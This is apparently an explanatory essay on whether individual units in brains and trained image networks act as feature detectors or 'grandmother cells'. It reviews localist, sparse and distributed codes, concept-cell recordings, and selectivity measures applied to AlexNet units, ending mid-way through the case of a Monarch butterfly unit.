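# Selective hidden units in trained neural networks: localist codes, sparse codes and feature detectors

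## What are feature detectors, and what are localist, sparse and distributed codes?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many small calculations. Its units, which are rough analogues of nerve cells, carry out these calculations. After training, some units respond strongly to one kind of input, such as pictures of dogs, and weakly to nearly everything else. Researchers have argued for decades about whether this kind of selectivity justifies a label such as "dog detector", first for nerve cells in animals and then for units in artificial networks. A unit that responds to dogs may still miss many of them, respond to other things as well, or have no effect on what the network does.

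### Units, layers and directions

The units of a network sit in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that arrive from the layer before it by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*. A common choice of *f* keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation, or activity. With inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … , weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … and constant *b*, the activation is

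*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*).

Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps so that the network's outputs come closer to the desired ones.

The first layer holds the input and the last holds the output. The units in between are hidden units, and neither the data nor the labels specify what they should respond to. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, point out that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and can use only the coding that the outside world provides.

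A network that sorts images into classes usually has one output unit per class. The training target for each image is a row of numbers with a one at the correct class and zeros everywhere else, which engineers call a one-hot output. If such a network has an output unit for "Monarch butterfly", a designer put it there. Nobody assigns classes to hidden units, so it is interesting to find one that responds mainly to butterflies.

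Two more terms need explaining. Many image networks are convolutional: a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so that a given pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. The responses to one set of weights, over all positions, make up a channel. Researchers usually treat a whole channel as one unit and take its largest or its average activation over the image. (In language models the word for a unit is "neuron", and it means one hidden element of a feed-forward block, a part of the model that processes each piece of text separately.)

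A direction is a weighted sum of the activations of the units in a layer. If three units have activations 3, 0 and 1, the direction with weights 0.5, −1 and 2 has the value 3.5. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

### From the frog's eye to the grandmother cell

The idea of a feature detector comes from the study of animal vision. Physiologists had tested the frog's optic nerve fibres with small spots of light and sorted them by whether they fired when the light came on, went off, or both. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that spots of light were a misleading stimulus. They placed a frog facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere, used magnets to move objects on its surface, and recorded from single fibres.

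Lettvin and colleagues found four main kinds of fibre, which responded respectively to sharp edges, small dark objects with a curved outline, moving edges and dimming. The second kind impressed them most. Such a fibre fired when a dark object about three degrees across or smaller passed through its part of the visual field, but not for the straight edge of a larger object. It did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, but it fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibre did not respond. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

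In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalls that he and Keffer Hartline had both recorded from the same cells, and that neither believed much of this account at first. But engineers were then beginning to see "feature extraction" as a necessary first step in pattern recognition, and the frog's retina seemed to do this.

A frog's fibre that responds to small dark objects is much less specific than a cell that responds to one particular person. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, credits the proposal of such specific cells to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who in 1967 predicted single "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. Konorski drew on the discovery that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific patterns, the effects of brain lesions in monkeys,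 and patients who had lost the ability to recognise one category of thing, such as faces. Soon afterwards, Gross and his colleagues found cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands and faces. The term "grandmother cell" came from a joke that Lettvin told his students around 1969.

*Single Units and Sensation* sets out Barlow's 1972 "neuron doctrine", five propositions about single cells and sensation. One is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. According to Gross, Barlow thought that one cell could not capture all the aspects of a percept, and proposed a small number of "cardinal" cells instead. The name alludes to the "pontifical" cell that William James imagined in 1890, since cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous.

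The dispute continues. The review *Grandmother cells and localist representations* (2017) reports that most neuroscientists reject the idea of grandmother cells without serious consideration, although brains and trained networks both contain highly selective units.

### One unit for each thing, or a pattern over many

In the simplest code, each thing has its own unit. Psychologists now usually call this code localist, though Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called it local in *Distributed Representations*. They argued for the main alternative, a distributed code, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A sparse code activates only a few units for each input, and each unit responds to only a few inputs.

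Suppose units are either on or off, and there are eight objects to tell apart. A localist code needs eight units, one for the cup, one for the key, and so on. A dense binary code needs only three, because three units have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. In general, *n* units can represent *n* things in a localist code and 2ⁿ in a dense one. If each object instead switches on exactly two of ten units, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs, so this sparse code can represent 45 objects. Each unit belongs to nine of those pairs, so it is on for 9 of the 45 objects.

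| Code | Units | Objects | Units on per object | Objects per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Localist | 8 | 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Dense | 3 | 8 | 1.5 of 3 on average | 4 of 8 |
| Sparse | 10 | 45 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 45 |

A researcher who records from one unit of the sparse code will find it active for nine of the 45 objects and silent for the other 36. The unit is selective, but it does not stand for any one of those nine objects, because identifying which one is present also requires knowing which other unit is active. Hinton and colleagues describe each unit as standing for a set of items, and the code as identifying an item by the intersection of the active units' sets.

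What the nine objects have in common then matters a good deal. If they are all made of metal, it is reasonable to say that the unit signals metal, and researchers would call it monosemantic: it responds to one thing, only the thing is a property and not an object. If the nine include a spoon, a parrot and a tax form, the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated. ("Seem" is doing some work here, since a person has to judge what counts as related.)

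Why would anyone prefer a code whose units are so hard to read? Part of the answer is economy. Hinton and colleagues consider units that encode the position of a point in a space of *k* dimensions, where each unit is on whenever the point lies inside that unit's round zone of radius *r*. As the point moves along a line, the pattern changes each time the point crosses the edge of a zone. The more edges it crosses, the more positions the code can distinguish, so with *n* units the accuracy is proportional to

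*n* · *r*ᵏ⁻¹.

Larger zones make the whole pattern more accurate, even though each unit becomes less specific. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. If each unit instead covers its own small, separate zone, accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of *n*. Hinton and colleagues note that broad zones blur nearby points that are present at the same time, and that the scheme suits only tasks in which neighbouring points call for similar responses.

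Distributed codes are also attractive because they generalise. When a network with a distributed code learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights affects every pattern that overlaps with the one for chimpanzees, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. In a localist network, learning the same fact changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections, and the designer has to add another mechanism to extend it to similar animals.

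Localist codes are better, though, at representing several things at once. Suppose that in the ten-unit code, units 1 and 2 stand for the cup and units 3 and 4 for the key. The cup and key together switch on units 1 to 4, but so would two other objects together, one coded by units 1 and 3 and the other by units 2 and 4. Psychologists call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe. According to Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, local codes can represent any number of things at once, sparse codes several, and dense codes only one.

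### Few active units, or few inputs per unit

"Sparse" has two meanings that are easily confused. Population sparseness means that each input activates few units. Lifetime sparseness, which Foldiak and Endres (2008) prefer to call selectivity in *Sparse coding*, means that each unit responds to few inputs. For on/off units, the average fraction of units that an input activates equals the average fraction of inputs that activate a unit. In the ten-unit code, each of the 45 objects activates two of the ten units, and each unit responds to nine of the 45 objects. Both fractions are 20 per cent, because both averages equal the 90 activations divided by the 450 object-unit pairs.

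The equality holds only for the averages. If the 90 ticks are rearranged so that all ten units are on for the same nine objects and off for the rest, each unit is exactly as selective as before, but no object has a sparse pattern, because nine objects activate all ten units and the other 36 activate none. If instead two units are on for all 45 objects and the other eight are always off, every object activates two units in ten, but no unit distinguishes between the objects. With graded activations, even the averages can differ, depending on the measure.

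Neither kind of sparseness determines whether a code is localist. The ten-unit code is sparse in both senses but contains no localist unit for any object. A code can also be localist without being sparse, because a localist unit may respond to objects other than its own. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, calls a model localist for faces, for example, if for every familiar face at least one unit responds maximally to it, even if that unit also responds quite strongly to similar faces.

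Page built a network of this kind with 110 units, each with weights copied from one of 110 pictures of faces, and computed a standard index for it: the square of the mean activity divided by the mean of the squared activities. For on/off units this is just the fraction that are on, so high values mean a dense code. The network scored 0.85 on average, both across units and across faces. Two neuroscientists whom Page cites, Rolls and Treves, treat values above about 0.60 as the mark of a "very distributed code", and yet this network was localist by construction. (When the things in question are classes with many members, such as breeds of dog, a strict version of the localist test asks that every member of one class activate the unit more than any non-member does.)

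Whether a code is localist or distributed also depends on the layer. Rolls had suggested that the brain could identify a face from a distributed pattern by taking a weighted sum of the activities, which amounts to measuring the pattern along a direction. Page replied that a unit in the next layer of a standard localist network computes exactly such a sum, so a single unit in one layer can represent a direction in the layer before it.

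### Three tests of a detector

To call a unit a detector is to claim more than selectivity. The literature asks three things of it:

- It rarely fires when the feature is absent.
- It rarely misses the feature when the feature is present.
- The network uses its signal.

Lettvin's joke, which Gross reprints, includes all of them. A neurosurgeon in the Urals finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, so they give no false alarms. They respond whether she is alive or stuffed, seen from the front or from behind, upside down, in a photograph or in a caricature, so there are no misses either. He then removes all these cells from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy wakes up remembering the blintzes he used to eat on Thursdays but has no idea who cooked them, so his brain had evidently been using the cells.

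A strict grandmother cell, Gross writes, would respond to only one face, and would do so across changes of size, orientation and colour. Even the most selective face cells that physiologists have recorded usually also fire, more weakly, to a variety of other faces. Invariance to changes in the face's appearance is needed to avoid misses, but it is easy to neglect. Barlow gave it equal weight in a later definition, quoted by Roy (2013) in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which requires a grandmother cell to be invariant to some changes as well as selective for others. When activations are graded, raising the threshold for counting a unit as "on" reduces false alarms but increases misses.

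Whether a unit's behaviour counts as a false alarm or a miss depends on how one names the feature. A black disc on a magnet sets off the frog's fibres, which is a false alarm if they are bug detectors but a correct response if they are detectors of small, dark, moving objects. A tenth of a second of darkness permanently ends their response to an object that has come to rest, so they stop responding to a motionless fly when a shadow passes over it. That is a miss for a bug detector but not for a movement detector. Similarly, the metal unit in the ten-unit code would perform very badly if it were treated as a spoon detector.

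Recording alone cannot show whether a network uses a unit's signal. Page's definition of a localist unit therefore requires its advantage over the other units to be "functionally important". In an artificial network, a unit may track a feature perfectly while its outgoing weights are close to zero, so nothing downstream depends on it. Experimenters usually check for this with ablation, setting the unit's activity to zero or to its average and testing what the network can no longer do. If several units carry the same signal, removing one of them may change nothing. Gross makes this point about grandmother cells, and Lettvin's surgeon had to remove the whole set. Damage after an ablation also does not show that a unit is localist, since removing one unit from the ten-unit code disturbs the patterns of nine objects.

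The frog experiments do not show whether the fibres meet this last requirement. Frogs leap at small moving things and will starve among food that does not move, which is consistent with how the fibres respond. But Lettvin and colleagues recorded from a frog that lay still, and they did not silence the "bug perceivers" to see whether a frog without them would still strike at a fly.

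## Does a selective response show that a unit stands for one thing?

Recordings from human patients came much closer than those from the frog's fibres to revealing a cell for one person. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and helps form memories.

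Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made at least one cell fire well above its resting rate, and in a later session showed three to eight different views of the people and things in those pictures. One cell in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for almost nothing else among the 87 pictures in that session. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. These share no visual pattern, so the cell seemed to respond to the person. Another electrode picked up responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Sydney Opera House.

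Of 993 recorded signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of one person, building, animal or object. Eight of the 51 responded to two such things. (Six of the eight were "multi-units", mixtures of spikes from several cells that the electrode could not separate, so some of these double responses may have come from two selective cells side by side.)

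Researchers now often call these concept cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each one codes for a single thing, and other findings soon gave reasons to be cautious about that idea. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*. Roy describes a cell that fired for the television host Oprah Winfrey's face and for her written and spoken name, but also, more weakly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

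### Responding to a thing and coding for it

Critics had objected to localist models on the grounds that brains do not work that way. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers replied that biology gives no reason to reject these models, and that highly selective cells are what a localist would expect to find. By his definition, which Roy quotes, a localist unit codes for one familiar thing and does not directly help represent anything else, and a researcher can interpret its output on its own.

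Bowers distinguishes what a unit codes for from what it responds to. His example is McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 interactive activation model of how people perceive letters and words. Its lowest layer has units for the strokes of letters, the next has a unit for each letter in each of four positions, and the top has a unit for each word. The input "blur" strongly activates the "blur" unit, but it also partly activates the "blue" unit because the words share their first three letters. The "blue" unit therefore responds to both words, though it stands only for "blue".

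Page uses the same point against a well-known argument for distributed coding. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee had recorded from 14 face-responsive cells in monkeys and estimated how many faces one could tell apart from the cells' activity. The number grew exponentially with the number of cells *N*, roughly as

3 × 2⁰·⁴ᴺ,

which gives about seven faces for three cells and 110 for thirteen. With one cell per face, they reasoned, the number should grow only in proportion to *N*, so the code had to be "truly distributed".

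Page imagines a cell that stands for his great-aunt. She looked like his grandmother, so the cell would respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother and hardly at all to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. A researcher could use the cell to tell those two apart even though it stands for neither. Several cells tuned to different faces carry partly independent information, so each extra cell helps to separate faces that none of them stands for. Page reproduced the pattern in the monkey data with his localist network for 110 faces.

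So a graded response does not refute localism. But it cannot confirm it either, since every cell has some stimulus that activates it most.

In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a 2010 reply to Bowers, Plaut and McClelland proposed that "codes for" only makes sense if it refers to the knowledge stored in a unit's connections, not its activity. In the interactive activation model, only the connections of the "time" unit record that those four letters make a word. Deleting that unit removes this knowledge from the model, so the knowledge is localist. The letter layer represents the same word with four active units, each of which also helps represent other words. That layer is therefore localist for letters and distributed for words, so calling it localist or distributed only makes sense if one specifies which of the two is being represented.

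Activity does not show where knowledge is stored, because localist knowledge can also produce activity spread over many units. Plaut and McClelland note that Bowers's evidence consists entirely of selective firing. I think they are right, although Bowers's stated aim was only to show that the recordings are compatible with localist models. *The Value of Failure in Science* argues that this aim is too modest, because showing that a theory could be true is weak support for it.

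### What a hundred pictures can show

Plaut and McClelland also doubted that the cells were as selective as they looked. They cite a study of monkeys in which one cell out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. The cell might have been responding to some detail that the first face shares with faces outside the set. They point out that one would have to test a cell on all possible things to establish that it responds to only one.

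The size of the problem is easy to work out. Suppose a cell responds to a fraction *a* of all the objects a person knows, and a researcher shows *n* of those objects, picked at random. The probability that the cell responds to exactly one of them is

*n* · *a* · (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With *a* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent. If the person knows 10,000 objects, the cell responds to 100 of them but still has that chance of looking like a cell for just one. The table gives the same calculation for other cells, also with 100 pictures.

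| Objects that activate the cell, out of 10,000 | Responds to no picture | Responds to exactly one | Responds to two or more | Share of responsive cells that respond to exactly one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | under 0.01% | 99.5% |
| 54 | 58.2% | 31.6% | 10.2% | 76% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 37.0% | 26.4% | 58% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3.1% | 96.3% | 3% |

The top row describes a true grandmother cell, which a researcher would almost never see respond. For this reason, Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that if half an hour of testing is enough to find a picture that drives a cell, the cell probably responds to other things as well.

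Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used this reasoning in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006) to estimate what fraction of things a cell responds to. They assumed that this fraction is the same for every cell and calculated which values fitted the number of responses in 1,425 recorded signals from 34 sessions. The likely range was 0.2 to 1 per cent, with a best estimate of 0.54 per cent under their stricter definition of a response. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each cell responds to some 50 to 150 of them.

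A typical session had 42 signals and 88 pictures. If each signal came from a pure grandmother cell for a different one of 10,000 things, and the pictures were drawn at random, the expected number of responsive cells would be 42 × 88 / 10,000, or 0.37 per session. The actual average was 7.9. The researchers chose celebrities, landmarks and family members that the patients knew, rather than drawing pictures at random, but if the cells were pure grandmother cells, this choice would have to explain a roughly twentyfold difference.

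Bowers suggests that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland answer that the estimate counts distinct things. If a cell responded to only one thing, and that one thing made up 0.2 per cent of the total, the total could be at most 1 / 0.002 = 500 things, which they consider far too few. But Waydo and colleagues mention a case in which a total of that size would be about right. If the cells signal that something is recent or familiar, the total might be the few hundred things that this memory system is currently tracking, and each cell might respond to only one or a few of them.

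In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin dispute the assumption that all the cells respond to the same fraction of stimuli. They fitted a model with two populations and concluded that fewer than 5 per cent of the detected cells belong to a distributed code, while the rest respond so rarely that they could be grandmother cells. Some of Waydo and colleagues' figures fit two populations better than one. With a fraction of 0.54 per cent, Waydo and colleagues expected about 16 responsive cells in a typical session, each responding to an average of 1.3 pictures. They found about half as many cells, which together responded to 16 pictures, an average of at least two each. However, Collins and Jin's case also depends on silent cells that the electrodes never registered, perhaps thirty for every reported one, and nobody knows what those cells respond to.

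Collins and Jin also describe how a distributed code can look like a localist one. In a memory model by John Hopfield, 1,000 on/off units store several hundred people. Each unit stands for one value of one property, such as a particular name, and each person is a pattern of 50 active units. No unit stands for a single person, because each is active for about 5 per cent of the people. But if a researcher tests the model with only ten people, about four in five of the units that respond at all will respond to exactly one person.

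Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argue in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* that "localist", "distributed" and "grandmother cell" codes are hard to tell apart in real data and lie on one continuum. They propose measuring how sparse a code is instead of labelling it. Page rejects the continuum and thinks a code cannot be "semi-localist". His own network is an awkward case for their proposal because it is localist but dense by a standard index. Sparseness is worth measuring, but doing so answers a different question from the one Bowers asked.

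### One grandmother and many tulips

So far "one thing" has not been defined, and Plaut and McClelland regard this as the most serious problem for localism. McClelland's maternal grandmother is clearly one thing, but the piece of toast that Bowers ate for breakfast on 28 February 2009 is a harder case. He cannot have had a unit for that piece of toast, because he had never seen it before, yet he recognised it.

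A localist can reply that the unit stands for toast in general, just as the "time" unit stands for every printing of the word. Plaut and McClelland then ask about kinds of toast, such as toast made from different breads, browned to different degrees, or spread with butter or Marmite. Wherever the localist stops adding units, a single unit will cover kinds of toast that differ in a way that matters in some situation. If the localist instead gives every remembered piece of toast its own unit, and all these units help recognize a new piece, the knowledge is spread over many units and is no longer localist. They argue that a distributed code avoids this difficulty because similar pieces of toast have overlapping patterns, and the overlap can change with experience.

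Bowers's rejoinder, also from 2010, concerns a tulip on McClelland's dining table. *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* repeats Bowers's argument that the theory needs a unit for that particular tulip only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and McClelland identifies a tulip when its activity passes a threshold. The look of the individual flower may come from the cells active at all levels of the visual system.

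This approach works for toast that nobody has seen before. It works less well for finer distinctions, because it relies on a pattern across many cells to represent them, as Plaut and McClelland said a network should. That is compatible with Page's view, since he never denied that localist models also contain distributed representations. The remaining disagreement is over whether there is also a unit at the top for each familiar thing.

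Even localists disagree about what counts as a thing. A commenter on Bowers's post objected that one's grandmother is an individual, not a category, so a cell for a category is by definition not a grandmother cell. Roy, however, counts cells for categories such as animals or houses as good evidence for grandmother cells. The disagreement matters for image networks because nearly all their labels are categories.

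### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that each face cell in monkeys responds to position along a single axis in a 50-dimensional "face space", so that a pattern over about 200 cells identifies a face. They found no cells selective for individual faces and took this to rule out grandmother cells. Bowers objects that the monkeys saw human faces they did not know. The grandmother cell hypothesis concerns how a brain recognises familiar things, so it does not predict that a monkey has a cell for an unfamiliar person.

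In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) extend the complaint to the main evidence against the grandmother cell hypothesis, which they say comes from studies of unfamiliar stimuli. They ask neuroscientists to compare the units of localist models with neurons that respond to things the subject can identify.

The complaint is fair for Chang and Tsao's experiment, which recorded from a visual area but used strangers' faces. The complaint doesn't weaken the estimate of 50 to 150 things per cell, because the epilepsy patients were looking at people and places they knew. The recordings from those patients have a different weakness as evidence about recognition. They come from the medial temporal lobe, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge that people who have lost parts of it on both sides can usually still perceive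 images normally.

### Selective cells that may do nothing

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that the cells exist but doubt that they do anything. They imagine a machine that measures a customer's weight, cholesterol and so on, and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. A network controls the four serving arms and a small lamp, which turns red for pie and green for salad. The lamp tracks the decision perfectly but has no influence on it. A grandmother cell might likewise respond selectively without influencing behaviour, or it might contribute to behaviour alongside so many less selective cells that losing it would change nothing. They think the second possibility is more likely.

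Their main evidence comes from monkeys that had learned to tell pictures of trees from pictures of other things. Thomas and two colleagues used recordings of 219 neurons in the monkeys' temporal cortex to train a decoder, a program that worked out from the activity which kind of picture the monkey had seen. It was right 83 per cent of the time. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category did not make the decoder significantly worse, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both categories and preferred one made it much worse.

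This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers removed the neurons' data from the decoder's input, but the monkeys kept all their neurons, so the result only shows what the decoder relied on. Bowers raises a similar objection to Chang and Tsao's face space, arguing that a decoder may succeed with cells that the brain does not use for the task. The 57 neurons were also poor candidates for grandmother cells, because none of them responded to every picture in its preferred category. They did not respond to many of the trees, which is probably why the decoder could do without them.

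*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* also uses decoders, applying them to 721 hippocampal neurons in 24 people who were remembering pictures from five categories. Relatively few neurons contributed nothing, and the paper concludes that the hippocampus represents the categories in a distributed way. This is evidence against the idea that a single cell represents each category. But some of the contributing cells might each respond to a single familiar member of a category, since a decoder could combine their responses to identify the category.

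Thomas and French's other argument is based on brain damage. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces, animals, or fruit and vegetables, but Thomas and French know of no patient who stopped recognising only a grandmother, or only zebras. A localist can answer that many cells stand for each thing and that a stroke destroys far more than one small group of cells. Thomas and French reply that similar cells tend to lie close together, so early Alzheimer's disease, where the damage is still small, should sometimes stop a patient recognising one person but not others. That expectation is reasonable, but it depends on doctors noticing a very narrow loss in a patient whose memory is failing more generally.

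### What changes in an artificial network

*Grandmother cells and localist representations* suggests that recordings from single units in artificial networks may help to explain why some neurons in brains are so selective. Bowers also cites trained networks as evidence that learning can produce grandmother cells. In such a network, an experimenter can record every unit, including the uninteresting ones, and can in principle run the whole training set through it. The 37 per cent problem disappears for those inputs, because one can count exactly how many images of each class activate a unit. "Familiar" also has a definite meaning, since the network has learned only from the training set.

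An experimenter can also inspect the weights, following a unit's connections to see what it could influence, which addresses Plaut and McClelland's point about knowledge. The experimenter can then switch the unit off and rerun the network itself, whereas Thomas and her colleagues could only rerun their decoder.

Even a perfectly selective response doesn't show that a unit stands for one thing, because someone has to choose the classes. A unit that responds to every Monarch butterfly in the training set, and to no other image, passes the strictest localist test for the class "Monarch butterfly". But it may be responding to orange wings with black veins, which the Viceroy, a different species, also has. If the training set contains no Viceroys, the experimenter will have to test the unit on a picture of one.

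## How is selectivity measured, and are there object detectors in image networks?

The best-known reports of detectors in image networks measured selectivity in different ways. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues described units for faces and for cats in a network that had learned from unlabelled images. In 2015 Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported "object detectors" in two convolutional networks, one trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes of object and the other into 205 kinds of scene. They judged each unit by the 60 images that activated it most. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compares where in an image a channel is active with where an object lies. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues compared a unit's average activation for one class with its average for everything else, and found that many units scored close to the maximum.

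Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied most of these measures to the same units, added some stricter ones, and concluded that such networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. Bowers, the defender of localist models, is a co-author. Whether that conclusion is right depends a good deal on arithmetic.

### What each measure counts

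Three quantities come up repeatedly. Each depends on a threshold, the activation above which a unit counts as "on":

- Recall is the share of a class's images that exceed the threshold.
- Precision is the share of the images above the threshold that belong to the class.
- The false-positive rate is the share of images outside the class that exceed the threshold.

Suppose three of ten images show Monarch butterflies. A unit's activations are 9, 6 and 0 for the butterflies and 7, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 for the other seven images. In the table, *A* is the class, μ_A is the unit's mean activation over the class, and μ_¬A is its mean over all other images.

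| Measure | Formula | Value for this unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict localist test | lowest activation in *A* > highest activation outside *A* | fails, since 0 < 7 |
| Top-*N* precision | members of *A* among the *N* most active images / *N* | 2/3 for *N* = 3 |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A) | 0.63 |
| Recall at perfect precision | members of *A* more active than every non-member / all members of *A* | 1/3 |
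| Maximum informedness | largest value of (recall − false-positive rate) over all thresholds | 0.52 |

Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated a unit most (*N* = 60) and asked people what they had in common. They called the unit an object detector if more than three quarters of the images showed the same thing. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the precision was 0.83. Gale and colleagues approximated this with class labels instead of human judges. Both versions ignore every image outside the top 60, however large the class is.

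*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) proposes a variant index that gives more weight to the images that activate the unit more. A value of 1 means that one class dominates the top images, and the paper links high values to a localist code. That link is doubtful, because an index built from the top images cannot measure how many members of the class fail to activate the unit.

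CCMAS uses every image. A score of *c* means the unit's mean activation for the class is (1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*) times its mean activation for all other images, so 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 3 and 0.9 to a ratio of 19. Researchers usually report the score for the class with the highest mean.

Recall at perfect precision is a graded version of the strict localist test, and a unit that scores 1 passes that test. But a single image from outside the class reduces the score to 0 if it activates the unit more than any other image does, however the unit responds to the others.

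Informedness is often written as recall + specificity − 1, where specificity is the share of non-members below the threshold. This equals recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses.

Network Dissection counts pixels instead of images. It uses Broden, a collection of 60,000 images with over a thousand concepts marked pixel by pixel, including objects, parts, materials, colours and textures. For each channel and each concept, it computes the intersection over union:

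IoU = pixels both highly active and marked / pixels highly active, marked, or both.

In Network Dissection, a channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04, according to *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper on the method. If several concepts pass, the channel is labelled only with the highest-scoring one. The calculation leaves out images that have no label of the same kind as the concept, so an image without any colour labels does not count for or against a "red" detector.

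A unit can reach the IoU cut-off of 0.04 with little overlap. If the active region and the marked region each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, since 77 / (2,000 − 77) = 0.04, so 92 per cent of the active region can lie off the object. But if each region covers 1 per cent of all the pixels and the two are unrelated, the expected IoU is only about 0.005. A unit that reaches 0.04 therefore has a real connection with the concept, though it may be a loose one.

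### Five thousand units in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues worked mainly with AlexNet, the 2012 network whose success is often credited with starting the modern era of neural network research. It has five convolutional layers, then two hidden layers (fc6 and fc7) in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and then 1,000 output units. Its training images came from ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes.

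They ran about 1.3 million photographs through the trained network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then examined 5,210 units: 233 of the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 of the 4,096 units in fc6 and 2,239 of the 4,096 in fc7.

None of them passed the strict localist test, but 1,487 of the fc7 units, about two thirds, had a CCMAS above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in any layer was 0.08, for an fc7 unit with a precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies. A recall of 0.08 means that at least one image of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch images did.

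The averages differ just as much. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports a mean CCMAS of 0.49 in conv5, 0.84 in fc6 and 0.85 in fc7. Mean precision over the 100 images that most activated each unit was 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 in the same layers, and mean recall at perfect precision was below 0.0025 in all three.

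CCMAS and precision can be highest for different classes. One fc7 unit has a CCMAS of 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among the images that activate it most is "orangutan", with 14 per cent of them. The gap between the top two CCMAS scores is also small on average in fc7, at 0.85 for the best class and 0.83 for the second-best. A high CCMAS therefore does not show that a unit prefers one class to all the others.

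Gale and colleagues also used invented data to show how CCMAS can mislead. If only one image activates a unit, and that image belongs to a class of 100, the unit's CCMAS is 1, the same as for a perfect grandmother cell. If every image activates the unit strongly, and the members of one class activate it slightly more than the rest, the unit passes the strict localist test but has a CCMAS of only 0.06. Page's face network, which is localist but active for nearly every face, would probably have a low CCMAS for the same reason.

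### The butterfly unit

Unit 1199 had the highest precision in layer fc6. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so its top-60 precision is 0.98 and it easily qualifies as a "Monarch butterfly detector" under Zhou and colleagues' rule. Its CCMAS is 0.92.

However, those 59 are fewer than one in twenty of the 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs in the data set. The others are spread over the unit's whole activation range, from 0 to 95, and 72 of them do not activate it at all. The zero-activation images that Gale and colleagues reproduce are easily recognisable as Monarchs.

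The high CCMAS requires very little. The unit's mean activation for Monarchs is 39.2, and a CCMAS of 0.92 follows if its mean for everything else is about 1.6:

(39.2 − 1.6) / (39.2 + 1.6) = 0.92.

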